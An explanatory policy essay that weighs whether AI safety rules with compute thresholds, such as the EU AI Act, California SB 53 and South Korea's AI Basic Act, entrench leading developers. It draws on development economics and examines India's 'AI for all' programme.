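# Catch-up development and resistance to AI safety rules that restrict capability

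## What do capability-restricting rules restrict, and who counts as a latecomer?

Catch-up development is the effort of a country that industrialised late to close the gap with richer ones, usually with the state steering credit, protection and learning towards chosen industries. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become one of those industries. The frontier consists of the few developers, nearly all in the United States and China, that build the most capable AI models. Firms and countries already at the frontier are incumbents, while those building an AI industry to catch up with them are latecomers.

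Governments have begun to write safety rules for the most capable AI models, and campaigners have proposed much stricter ones. A capability-restricting rule limits how capable a model anyone may build, limits who may use it, or imposes duties that apply to highly capable models. Some latecomers object that such rules would keep the current leaders ahead. India, the most populous latecomer, uses the slogan "AI for all" for its AI policy and hosted the AI Impact Summit, a meeting of governments and companies, in February 2026.

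Whether the objection holds depends a good deal on the rule. A duty to report test results affects a firm that is behind very differently from a ban on training.

### Compute as a stand-in for capability

The rules with numbers in them mostly count arithmetic. A model consists of parameters, often many billions of them, and training adjusts those numbers again and again until the model's outputs fit the data. Each multiplication or addition along the way is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total over the whole process. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate it as

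C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training.

FLOP here means the total number of operations, though people often confuse it with operations per second. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026), for example, describes the Korean threshold as a number of operations per second. Speed only determines how long it takes to reach the total. A current AI chip performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so ten thousand of them running at full speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days and 10^26 in about four months. Crossing the higher threshold requires a large data centre and the money to build or rent it.

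South Korea offers a worked case from further down the scale. In August 2026 its science ministry and a public agency opened 29 sets of training data that five teams had built, with 15 billion won of public money, in a state project for home-grown models. Shin & Kim's *Full Opening of 29 AI Training Datasets* (2026), a Korean law firm's note, puts the total at about 1.56 trillion tokens, enough in theory for a model of 70 to 80 billion parameters. With 75 billion the formula gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, some fourteen times below the EU's threshold and 140 times below California's. (The teams' own training runs may have been a good deal larger, since the release covers only data from the project's first stage.)

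Regulators worry about what a model can do, but they use training compute as a proxy because it can be measured. The recital behind the EU's threshold, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes training compute as just "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". California's SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires officials to review its definitions every year, taking into account whether a developer can know before training starts that the rule will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on all of these criteria, while a capability test does badly on the first because there is no model to test before training.

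The approximation also becomes outdated. Cheaper chips let more developers reach a fixed threshold, and better methods let a model below it do what once took a model above it. Latecomers stay exempt if regulators keep raising the threshold along with the frontier, but they will eventually be covered if regulators hold it fixed or lower it to account for better methods. The EU recital provides for adjustment as technology changes, including algorithmic improvements. In South Korea, the trade group BSA (2026) expects a working group under the science ministry to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion.

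### Four kinds of rule

A threshold duty is an obligation, such as testing or reporting, that starts once a model's training compute passes a stated amount. The EU's AI Act contains one.

A cap goes much further and bans building models above a stated level of compute or capability. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for something close to a cap. It would prohibit developing superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental work) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public backs it. The statement sets the limit by capability rather than compute, which leaves open who would decide whether a given model is superintelligent.

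A pause is a temporary halt or agreed slowdown in development, either at the frontier only or for everyone. The same institute's open letter of March 2023 asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Under that wording, a latecomer with nothing near GPT-4 could have carried on as before and even used the time to narrow the gap, whereas a halt to all training would have held every laboratory at its current level.

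Access controls limit who may buy advanced chips or use a given model. The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the access restrictions of 2026 covered models as well as chips. These controls burden the would-be buyer, who may have built nothing yet, whereas threshold duties apply to whoever builds the large model.

### The thresholds in law

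The EU's law has the lowest threshold of the three most relevant here. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model (one that serves many different tasks) carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were making at the time.

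The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the 10^25 threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It weighs the criteria in Annex XIII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

Providers of models in the systemic-risk class must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure against attack, according to an unofficial *EU AI Act* summary. Providers may show that they comply by following a code of practice or, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, by proving it to the Commission through other adequate means. Even for models outside this class, providers must prepare technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model,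 comply with copyright rules and summarize the training content.

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations. Every developer of such a model must publish a short transparency report with each release, covering details such as intended uses and supported languages. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger. Heavier duties apply only to a developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. That developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments at each release, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models.

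Because of the words "together with its affiliates", an AI laboratory inside a big Indian or Korean conglomerate would face the heavier duties if it ever trained a model above 10^26, however far behind the frontier it was. A start-up with plenty of investors' money but few customers would escape those duties even after a very large training run.

South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the figure to a decree. The law firm Shin & Kim, citing Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree that took effect on 22 January 2026, gives it as 10^26 FLOP, as does the US Commerce Department in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The government revised the decree in July 2026, apparently without changing the figure. The summary in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concerns public procurement and support for start-ups and other users, and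 BSA still gave 10^26 as the current number in late August.

To fall under the Korean duty, a model must meet the compute threshold, use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. BSA reads these conditions as cumulative. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* predicted that the rule would reach only a very limited set of advanced models. A covered model's developer must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, set up a risk management system and submit the results to the science minister. A draft notice from the summer of 2026 would also require a first report within 24 hours of learning of a safety incident. Developers who don't comply face few consequences for now, because the ministry has postponed most investigations and fines for at least a year and the maximum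 fine under the Act is, according to Lee, 30 million won (about $20,000).

The three laws require testing, disclosure or reporting, but none forbids anyone to train a model of any size. Complying is still a burden, as critics of the Korean Act have said. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the Act's compute threshold blunt and its reporting rules heavy on process. But the burden is staff work and delay, and it begins only after a developer has found the chips and money for a very large training run.

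How the rules count later training could matter more to latecomers than the thresholds themselves. Many latecomers adapt an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has published. All three regimes add later training to the model's compute total, so a firm could in principle push another developer's model over the threshold. BSA complains that under the Korean draft this firm would then have every duty, including assessing training decisions it didn't make and can't inspect, while the original developer, whose model was just under the threshold, would have none. In practice, fine-tuning usually adds little to the total, so the problem would arise only for a model already close to 10^26.

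### The safety case

Supporters of these rules argue that capability itself is dangerous. A model good enough to help a skilled biologist or a security engineer may also help someone who wants to release a pathogen or break into a power grid, and a model that acts on its own may do harm without being told to. SB 53's findings list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as risks. The statute counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident of this kind could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Much of that harm would fall on people who never bought the product, some of them in other countries, so the developer has too little incentive of its own to pay for prevention. The duties apply to the most capable models because such abilities should appear in them first, and testing those models can give everyone else some warning.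 The California legislature also found that large developers' voluntary reporting was too uneven to rely on.

This reasoning supports disclosure fairly directly. It supports a cap or a pause only with the added assumption that testing will miss the dangerous abilities or that developers won't be able to fix what the tests find. People who accept the case for threshold duties often reject that assumption.

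It also does not permanently exempt latecomers. SB 53 is meant to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but its findings state that their models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that further legislation may then be necessary. If a given level of capability is dangerous, latecomers' models will be dangerous when they reach it, even if the frontier has moved further ahead by then.

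### Who is behind, and by how much

The United States and China are at the frontier, though China is both an incumbent and the main target of American chip controls. India belongs to a middle group, along with South Korea, France and others, that trains its own smaller models and often talks about sovereign AI, meaning models, data and computing capacity under a country's own control. Most countries train no significant models and import what they use. The boundaries between these groups are loose, and a country can lag in models but be strong in another part of the industry, as South Korea is in memory chips.

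In its *AI Action Plan*, South Korea's National AI Strategy Committee (2026) aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers, more or less conceding the first two places. South Korea still has a threshold duty, and so does the EU, whose developers are also mostly behind the frontier. Only California's law comes from the place where the incumbents are based. These cases count against any claim that latecomers as such reject these rules.

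A latecomer state and a latecomer firm can want different things. The state may gain from a rule with a capability threshold that no domestic model reaches, because the rule gives it some control over the foreign models its citizens use. South Korea, for instance, requires large foreign AI suppliers without a Korean office to appoint a local representative, who must help submit the results of the suppliers' safety measures. A firm that trains its own models wants cheap chips and protection from foreign suppliers. A firm that builds an app on an American model instead wants that model to stay available at a low price, so a policy that favours domestic models may well hurt it.

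Korean politics shows some of this strain. Lee reports lawmakers' boast that 80 to 90% of the AI Basic Act promotes industry, but also a December 2025 survey in which 98% of 101 local AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. Hardly any of those start-ups can have been near 10^26 FLOP. Their difficulties are with other parts of the Act, such as its unclear definition of "high-impact" AI and its identical treatment of small and large firms. The request to postpone the notice on the compute-based duties came from BSA, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI.

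## Why would such rules entrench the countries and firms already ahead?

Korean start-ups complained about the cost of obeying a law. Latecomers also raise a broader objection, that even a rule that costs little to obey could keep today's leaders ahead. A rule entrenches the leaders when it makes it harder for latecomers to catch up. This reasoning comes from economists who studied how Germany, Japan and South Korea caught up, and from a long dispute over whether the leading countries tried to stop others from following.

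### How late industrialisers caught up

Karl Marx thought that a less developed country could see its own future in an industrial one. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, called this a half-truth, because being behind changes how a country develops. A backward country (his term) can buy machines that others spent decades perfecting, so its industry may grow faster once it starts. But it lacks things that Britain had, such as merchants with savings to invest, and must find substitutes. German industry relied on large banks and Russian industry on the state. Gerschenkron argued that such institutions played a larger part the further behind a country began.

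Amsden (1989), in *Asia's Next Giant*, applied this thinking to South Korea. She argued that Britain industrialised by invention, Germany and the United States by innovation, and the countries that followed in the twentieth century by learning, which meant making borrowed technology work. Learners have no new products to sell, so they compete on low wages, state support and small improvements on the factory floor. Low wages alone weren't enough. In *East Asia's Challenge* (1990), a short version of the argument in The American Prospect, Amsden wrote that in the 1960s Japan's higher productivity outweighed Korea's and Taiwan's lower wages even in cotton spinning.

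So the South Korean government offered cheap credit with conditions. It nationalised the banks and in effect created three tiers of interest rates. Borrowers on the informal market paid real interest of 15 to 20%, important borrowers paid the banks about a quarter of that, and the most favoured firms in chosen industries got foreign loans at rates below inflation. In return, the state negotiated export targets, capped prices and generally punished poor performers. Amsden thought this discipline explained why subsidies worked in South Korea and disappointed elsewhere. She wrote that governments in Turkey and India had mostly handed out subsidies without such conditions.

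In *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, Johnson (1982) argued that the speed and form of Japan's growth cannot be explained without its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). He took the United States as the model of a regulatory state, which sets the rules of competition and leaves the outcome to firms, and Japan as the model of a developmental state, which decides which industries the country ought to have and helps them grow.

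Johnson, in *Political institutions and economic performance*, describes officials who adjust incentives and private firms that pursue profit, each reacting to the other, so this was not a command economy. Firms sometimes found opportunities that no bureaucrat had thought of, as when East Asia's wig exports boomed after manufacturers switched from human to synthetic hair.

In *Governing the market*, Wade (1990) rejected both the free-market account of Taiwan's growth and the account that credited government intervention. He examined how markets and officials divided decisions about allocating resources. Officials had many such decisions to make, because large state enterprises initially produced over half of Taiwan's manufacturing value added. In *Lessons from East Asia's Development Experience*, Wade (2005) remarks that "governing the market" sounds more acceptable than central planning.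 TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, began in 1987 with Taiwan's government as its largest shareholder.

The results were large. By Johnson's figures, income per head in 1950 was $146 in South Korea and $150 in Nigeria. By 1980 it was $1,553 in South Korea and $670 in Nigeria, despite Nigeria's oil.

### Infant industries, learning by doing and leapfrogging

Infant-industry protection is a temporary measure, usually a tariff or an import ban, to protect an industry that can't compete yet but might learn to. Online Library of Liberty's *Friedrich List and Manufacturing Power* credits Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, with making the argument for it explicit in 1791. The German economist Friedrich List gave the argument its best-known form half a century later, and conceded that a nation "must sacrifice some present advantages in order to insure to itself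 future ones".

South Korea's carmakers are the textbook example of an infant industry. For 25 years, South Koreans drove only domestic cars, and nobody abroad drove them. Eventually the firms had to export, and Hyundai became one of the world's largest carmakers.

Economists usually set protection a double test. The industry must in time survive without help, and its later benefits must outweigh what the public paid while it grew up:

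Σ Bₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ > Σ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that the money could have earned elsewhere. Long infancies struggle to pass. At a rate of 8%, a dollar of benefit that arrives after 25 years counts for about 15 cents today.

An infant industry can only grow up if producers get better by producing, which economists call learning by doing. They often describe it with a curve:

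c(Q) = c₁ × Q⁻ᵇ

Here c₁ is the cost of the first unit, Q is the number of units the firm has produced so far, and c(Q) is the cost of the next unit. With b at about 0.32, cost falls by 20% each time Q doubles. Suppose a leader has made 64 units and a latecomer has made one. The latecomer is six doublings behind, so its costs are about 3.8 times as high. If each then makes another 64 units, the leader doubles its experience once and the latecomer doubles its own six times, so the latecomer's costs are then only about a quarter higher than the leader's. But few customers will pay 3.8 times the leader's price, so without protection the latecomer never gets to make those 64 units.

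Amsden documents the process at the steelmaker POSCO. Its workers took 32.65 hours to produce a ton of steel in 1975 and 9.62 in 1984, while the average Japanese mill of the same type went from 10.8 to 6.5. POSCO went from three times the Japanese figure to one and a half times. Learning doesn't explain all of the gain, because POSCO was also adding bigger and newer plants in those years. The effect of learning is clearer at its first blast furnace, where output per cubic metre more than doubled within six months with the same equipment.

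Leapfrogging means skipping a stage the leaders went through. Older steel mills cast molten metal into ingots, then reheated and rolled them, whereas continuous casting turns the molten metal straight into slabs. POSCO initially judged continuous casting too difficult, and by 1985 it still used the method for only about half its steel. It planned its second site, at Kwangyang, with no ingot casting. A firm with no old plant to write off can skip a stage more easily than an established one, though POSCO did so after a decade of practice with the older method.

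### List's ladder and Chang's

In *The National System of Political Economy*, List criticizes Britain, which had grown strong behind tariffs and shipping restrictions, for then urging free trade on everyone else. He says the man who has reached the summit "kicks away the ladder by which he has climbed up". When Britain banned Indian manufactures in 1721, he writes, its ministers openly declared that a nation grows rich by importing raw materials and exporting manufactured goods. A century later, by his account, the French minister Villèle told his British counterpart that France would open its market once French industry was ready.

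List adds that a leading nation can do nothing wiser than confess "in penitent tones" that it was wrong all along. An AI laboratory that races to the frontier and then urges caution on everyone else would closely fit that description, even if it were sincere.

In *Kicking Away the Ladder*, Chang (2002) criticized rich countries for pressing poor ones to open their markets and enforce strong patents. Nearly all of the rich countries, he argues, had used tariffs and subsidies themselves. The United States was the most heavily protected economy in the world between the Civil War and the Second World War. Switzerland had no patent law until 1907, and the Netherlands went without one from 1869 to 1912, so both could copy foreign inventions freely.

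Chang also extends the argument to institutions, which brings it closer to the dispute over AI. List had complained that Britain was talking other countries out of using protective tariffs. Chang also objects to holding developing countries to standards that the leaders didn't meet at the same stage. By his reckoning, Britain in 1820 was somewhat richer than India was when he wrote, yet it had no central bank, no income tax and hardly any labour regulation. New institutions are costly to set up and run, so he warns against demanding that developing countries upgrade theirs too quickly. A country trying to catch up could raise the same objection to an AI safety regime.

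### The quarrel over the history

Economists have attacked Chang's history on several grounds. *A Quantitative Failure* (Macdonald 2025) treats Chang's book as a leading defence of the protectionism that populists in developing countries favour. The fullest critique here is *Kicking Away the Ladder* (Irwin 2004), a review by a trade economist at Dartmouth. Irwin accepts that high tariffs and fast growth went together in the United States, but argues that this doesn't show the tariffs caused the growth. The country began with high literacy, widespread landownership, secure property rights and a huge internal market, and might have prospered despite its trade policy.

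Irwin also objects that Chang studied only countries that succeeded. Chang found that they had used protection but didn't check whether countries that failed had used even more of it, so his sample can't show whether protection helped. Irwin doubts, too, that anyone has removed the ladder. Article XVIII of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar trade treaty, lets governments use trade measures to promote chosen industries for the sake of development. Many governments stopped doing so because the results disappointed them, and Irwin names India and China among those that gained by opening up to trade.

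Many protected infant industries never became competitive. India closed its car market too, and Hindustan Motors kept building the Ambassador, a version of a 1950s British Morris, with modest changes until 2014. Brazil reserved its market for small computers for domestic firms until the early 1990s, and its businesses paid well above world prices for machines that lagged behind those sold abroad. Even Japan, which tried to build a domestic aircraft industry during its boom years, fell far short of its planners' goals.

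Irwin's objections most weaken Chang's strongest claim, that infant-industry promotion was the key to how most rich countries developed. Amsden's work is harder to dismiss on the same grounds because she compared countries that got different results from similar tools and spent almost ten years examining factories. Her evidence supports a narrower claim, that protection can work when the state makes firms earn it.

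### The argument about AI

Applied to rules that restrict AI capability, the ladder argument has five premises.

1. Building AI capability is a main route to later income and security.
2. The skill to build AI comes from building it.
3. Restrictions either cost latecomers more than incumbents per unit of output or freeze relative positions.
4. The incumbents grew before the rules existed.
5. Nobody offers latecomers compensation.

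Therefore, the rules entrench the incumbents.

The third premise nearly establishes the conclusion by itself, because a rule that burdens latecomers more, or keeps them at their current level, makes the gap harder to close. The claims about building explain why the gap would matter and why it would last. The head start and the missing compensation are more about fairness. The argument doesn't depend on List's suspicion that the leaders are acting in bad faith, since a rule written purely out of fear of a pandemic could have the same effect.

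Even if such rules would entrench the countries and firms already ahead, that would not show the rules are wrong. When South Korea protected its steelmakers, foreign competitors lost sales, but nobody abroad faced a new risk of mass death. If the safety case for AI rules is right, unrestricted AI development would create such a risk, and entrenchment is a harm to weigh against it and perhaps to compensate for.

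Such rules take a larger share of a small developer's budget because some compliance expenses don't shrink with the size of the firm. If testing staff, lawyers, security and reports cost $20 million a year, they take up 0.2% of a $10 billion annual budget but 20% of a $100 million one, leaving less for chips and engineers. Exemptions for small firms lower the share they pay, as do duties that grow with the number of models a firm releases.

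A ban can freeze positions even if it imposes no compliance costs. If the leader's best model took ten times as much training compute as the latecomer's, a halt to all training keeps the ratio at ten to one while it lasts. On the learning curve, the latecomer's cost would stay at 3.8 times the leader's. How far actual rules freeze positions or impose compliance costs depends on where the thresholds lie and who has to stop.

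### Building AI or using it

Countries may not need to build AI to prosper. Most of the gain from a general-purpose technology goes to the people who use it, and plenty of countries grew rich on electricity without making the best turbines. Irwin cites work by the economic historian Stephen Broadberry, who found that the United States overtook Britain in income per head largely by raising productivity in services, with manufacturing playing a smaller part. By analogy, a latecomer whose hospitals, banks and farms use AI well could do better than one that spends the same money trying to build frontier models. Brazil's computer policy is a warning, because it helped computer makers at the expense of every user.

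Defenders of building domestic models reply that users depend on their suppliers. A foreign company can raise its prices or withdraw a model, and its government can order it to stop selling. This worry isn't just hypothetical, since the United States already uses licences to control chip exports. List recalls British politicians declaring in Parliament that North America shouldn't be allowed to make even a horseshoe nail, a policy over which customers in the colonies had little say.

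An invented example shows how much the risk of a cut-off matters. Suppose foreign AI models add $80 billion a year to a large latecomer economy, after the $10 billion it pays for them. Building equally good models at home would cost $12 billion a year, $2 billion more than buying. But if there is a 10% chance each year that the supplier cuts the country off, buying also carries an expected loss of $8 billion a year, which makes building $6 billion better. If the country could fall back on open-weight models that keep three quarters of the benefit, a cut-off would cost it only $20 billion. The expected loss would then drop to $2 billion, and building would just break even with buying.

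Dependence on foreign AI can justify building a domestic model, and the case is stronger when a cut-off is more likely and the alternatives are worse. But it justifies less than some advocates of sovereign AI want. A country that trains its own model on imported chips still depends on a foreign supplier, one step earlier in the supply chain. Protection against a cut-off also doesn't require the best model. A domestic model a year or two behind may be enough to keep a tax office or a hospital running, and a regulatory threshold set near the frontier may never apply to it.

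Security is a stronger reason than income to have at least some AI capacity at home. Armed forces and intelligence agencies can't easily send secret material through a foreign company's servers, and a hostile government won't sell them its best tools. For income, the first premise is probably true of only the few countries with the capital and engineers to sell AI to others. It could prove true of more countries if builders capture most of the profits by charging users close to what the technology is worth to them, but competition between suppliers and free open-weight models both push prices down.

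### Learning without the largest models

POSCO's history is good evidence that skill comes from building. Before its first mill opened, 597 of its employees had trained abroad, and steelworkers rehearsed their jobs in an open field, shouting orders. Managers at first did without computerised process control, which was common in modern mills elsewhere, because they believed it would get in the way of learning how the plant behaved. With each expansion POSCO did more of the engineering itself, and its payments to foreign engineers fell from $6.13 per ton of new capacity in the first phase to 11 cents in the fourth.

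AI know-how may be easier to transfer than this. Amsden observes that as technology drew more on science, engineers could write more of it down, which made it easier to transfer. AI researchers write down a great deal in papers and code, and an open-weight model comes with the finished parameters. The craft of very large training runs is still hard to write down, including how to keep thousands of chips working together for months and how to notice early that a run is going wrong. A team can learn much of this, though probably not all of it, on smaller runs that fall below every threshold.

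Amsden's learners made established products with borrowed methods, some way behind the frontier, and got steadily better at it. One AI counterpart is a firm that adapts an open-weight model to Hindi or Korean and makes it cheap and reliable in daily use. Another is a firm that trains its own models from scratch with published methods. This second firm is closer to POSCO, which made steel rather than just using it. Threshold duties barely affect the first firm and reach the second only when it grows large, while access controls can stop both early. The premise about learning is therefore a stronger argument against access controls than against threshold duties.

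POSCO also had willing teachers in the Japanese firms that designed most of its first mill, supplied credit and trained its staff. Those firms later had to compete with it. The leading American laboratories guard their training methods, although some Chinese developers publish their models and much of how they made them.

### The head start and the missing compensation

The fourth premise is historically correct. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Californian and Korean thresholds followed in January 2026.

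However, Irwin's objections to Chang also apply here. The leaders grew without rules, but that doesn't show that the lack of rules caused their growth. Nearly every country lacked AI rules in 2020, and very few produced a frontier model. Capital, cloud computing and a concentration of researchers seem a likelier explanation. A compute threshold also gives newcomers some of the freedom the leaders had. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute below 10^26 FLOP, so a firm in California or South Korea could train a model of that size today without triggering the compute-based duties. Incumbents' new models are also subject to those duties if they exceed the threshold.

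Incumbents still benefit from their head start because they can pay for compliance out of revenue they built up before it was required. The closest parallel to Switzerland's years without a patent law may be the collection of training data. The leading laboratories collected text from the web before courts had settled what copyright allowed, while the EU's copyright duty now applies to latecomers' models too. Rights holders have since sued several of the early movers, so they have faced some legal costs for what they collected.

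The argument assumes that latecomers aren't compensated for accepting limits. This is the premise governments could most easily change, but it is largely true of the laws now in force. None of the three offers foreign latecomers money, chips or access to models in return, though South Korea's law supports the country's own industry. Exemptions based on compute or revenue spare small developers some expense, but they don't make up for lost ground. The three laws also have no counterpart to GATT's Article XVIII, since their thresholds are the same for developers in rich and poor countries.

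A latecomer could ask for computing time, engineering training, guaranteed access to models or a longer exemption. If Amsden is right about South Korea, the terms of such help would matter as much as the amount. An exemption from safety rules is a form of protection, and a government that wants one on infant-industry grounds ought to say when it will end and what its firms must achieve by then.

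## What does India mean by "AI for all"?

In June 2018 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published a national AI strategy under the hashtag #AIforAll. The strategy concentrated on health care, farming, education, cities and transport, where NITI Aayog doubted that markets alone would bring AI to ordinary Indians quickly enough. NITI Aayog also pictured India as a "garage" where firms would develop AI products for other developing countries. The slogan began as a development policy, not a position on frontier models, because no government was then writing rules about training compute.

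In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth about 104 billion rupees (then some $1.25 billion) over five years. In July 2025 the IT ministry, known as MeitY, appointed a committee to write a governance framework. The committee's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) came out that November. In the preface Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, credits Prime Minister Narendra Modi with the vision of "AI for All".

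### Three aims in one phrase

By 2025, India used "AI for all" to mean wide use of AI, the capacity to build it in India, and a say in global AI rules.

"AI for all" has included wide use from the start. Sood writes of better diagnosis in rural clinics, lessons in local languages and help for farmers facing a changing climate. The committee recommends tax rebates and loans for small firms that adopt AI. It also wants developers to build on India's digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity and payments that hundreds of millions of Indians already use.

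S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, complains in his foreword that a few global players hold the computing power, data and models, and he presents the Mission as a way for India to become technologically self-reliant. In February 2026, the government's Press Information Bureau (2026) described the ambition as building the "full AI stack", which would mean every layer from chips to applications.

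The committee believes its approach to AI rules could benefit the Global South, where most of the world's people live. It asks the government to make AI governance part of foreign policy and to deliver results as host of the AI Impact Summit.

These aims can conflict. A hospital that wants the best model at the lowest price may well choose an American or Chinese one, which does nothing for Indian developers. A treaty that India helped write could give it influence but also limit what its laboratories may train later. Export controls on chips damage both use and capacity, whereas a testing duty on frontier developers might only delay a new model's arrival in India by a few weeks. So a government could believe in AI for all and still accept quite a few of the rules that latecomers are expected to resist.

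### Innovation over restraint

The committee organised its advice around seven principles, which it calls sutras. It adapted them from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. One principle, "Innovation over Restraint", is that "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint."

The opening condition makes the principle much weaker than its title suggests. Read literally, the principle only breaks ties. An official who had good reason to think that a model would help someone build a biological weapon wouldn't be facing a tie, so the sutra wouldn't apply. But the condition can get lost when people repeat the principle. The Press Information Bureau's summary omits it and describes the guidelines as putting innovation ahead of restraint.

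The committee prefers to regulate how people use AI, through the regulators of sectors such as banking and health, rather than the underlying technology. It concluded that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage, given its current assessment of the risks. Companies would start with voluntary commitments, some of which might become compulsory as the industry matured. The long-term part of the action plan includes new laws for new risks and capabilities, so an AI law was still possible in November 2025.

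The committee wants to start gently because it thinks heavy rules would burden the industry in its "nascent stage". This is close to the infant-industry argument, with light regulation in place of a tariff. It has the weakness economists usually find in such arguments, because the committee doesn't say at what date, firm size or level of capability the industry stops being an infant.

The resemblance is also limited, because light AI regulation doesn't shelter Indian firms from foreign competition. A tariff on imported steel favours domestic mills over foreign ones, whereas light AI rules spare OpenAI and Google the same paperwork in India that they spare a start-up in Bengaluru. The start-up may still benefit more because it has a smaller budget.

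The committee's six categories of risk include severe ones such as loss of control over AI systems and threats to national security, alongside malicious use, discrimination, poor transparency and what it calls systemic risks. To address loss of control, it recommends that people review AI decisions at critical points. Where events move too fast for human review, as in algorithmic trading, it suggests circuit breakers and other automatic limits. For critical sectors, it also suggests regular testing and audit trails.

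The Indian committee uses "systemic risk" to mean disruption of the AI supply chain through market concentration, geopolitical instability and regulatory changes. In EU law, the term refers to danger from the model itself. Under the committee's definition, a foreign government's decision to restrict a model can be one of the risks that policy should guard against.

The committee wants an India-specific risk framework based on empirical evidence of harm, with a national database to which organisations could report incidents without fear of penalties. This makes sense for deepfakes, fraud or biased lending, because these harms happen often and officials can learn from early cases. The danger of a rare catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted epidemic, is harder to measure this way because the evidence would come too late. For that sort of risk, regulators need tests of what a model can do.

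### Chips, model-builders and a safety institute

Computing is the largest part of the Mission. By the end of August 2025, the Mission was offering start-ups, researchers and developers more than 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) at subsidised rates. It was also building a secure cluster of 3,000 newer GPUs for government and strategic work. NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* quotes Vidhi Udayshankar, a lawyer at Ikigai Law, as saying that the shared total has since passed 45,000. That is a lot for a public programme, but many users share it, whereas Elon Musk's xAI had put about 100,000 such chips into a single site in Memphis by late 2024.

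Udayshankar also says the Mission has selected 20 home-grown foundation models (large general models that others can adapt) for support. Under the guidelines, the state covers up to 25% of a project's computing costs for the four start-ups in the first phase, providing 40% of its contribution as a grant and 60% in return for equity. The grant therefore covers at most 10% of the computing costs, and the founders have to find at least 75% themselves.

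Smaller programmes provide data and training. The AIKosh platform held 1,500 datasets and 217 models in August 2025, and data owners control who may use their data. Training schemes were supporting more than 500 doctoral fellows, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates.

The AI Safety Institute belongs to the same Mission. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced the institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners. Under the guidelines, it should do research, draft standards, test systems for safety and explain to companies how existing law applies to AI. It can't punish anyone, because enforcement stays with the sector regulators.

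The institute's output is harder to determine. The Mission's safety programme has funded projects on detecting deepfakes, measuring bias and making trained models forget particular data. These projects are sensible given India's problems, but a minister could not use them to find out whether a new frontier model can break into a power grid.

The government has even been inconsistent about whether the institute exists. Krishnan wrote in his foreword that the Mission had already set it up. Three months later, the Press Information Bureau listed it among the new bodies that the guidelines recommend establishing, and by late November 2026 officials were telling NDTV that the government was considering a safety institute. The officials may have meant a larger, statutory body. Still, these statements suggest that the institute was not publishing important tests every few months.

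### How far is this a developmental state?

India's government is steering the development of AI. It has chosen AI as an industry the country should have, picks the firms that receive help, and pays for part of their learning. It is also backing chip-making through a programme called Semicon 2.0, with an outlay that Udayshankar puts at 1.275 trillion rupees. That is about twelve times the IndiaAI Mission's original budget, which suggests the government knows that India's dependence is greatest in chips.

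Two parts of the East Asian recipe are missing or weak, however. One is protection from foreign competition. India has not closed its AI market as South Korea closed its car market, and Indians can use any American chatbot. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of one of its paid plans. An Indian firm that sells a Hindi assistant must compete with that free offer from its first day, and the state's 25% doesn't cover the cost of winning customers.

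The other is discipline, meaning the conditions on state help that Amsden found in South Korea but mostly not in India. The equity share in the new scheme improves on a plain handout because the public gains if a start-up does well. But the guidelines attach no export target or deadline to it. If a project fails, the state is left with worthless shares, and the guidelines don't stop the same founders from applying again.

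Reliance on imported chips also limits India's ability to catch up in AI. An Indian laboratory must buy new foreign processors every few years to stay competitive, and a foreign government can refuse the licence. POSCO, by contrast, could buy a Japanese steel plant once and then learn to run, extend and copy it. Semicon 2.0 may reduce India's dependence on foreign chips in time, though India is starting with older and simpler chips than those used to train large models.

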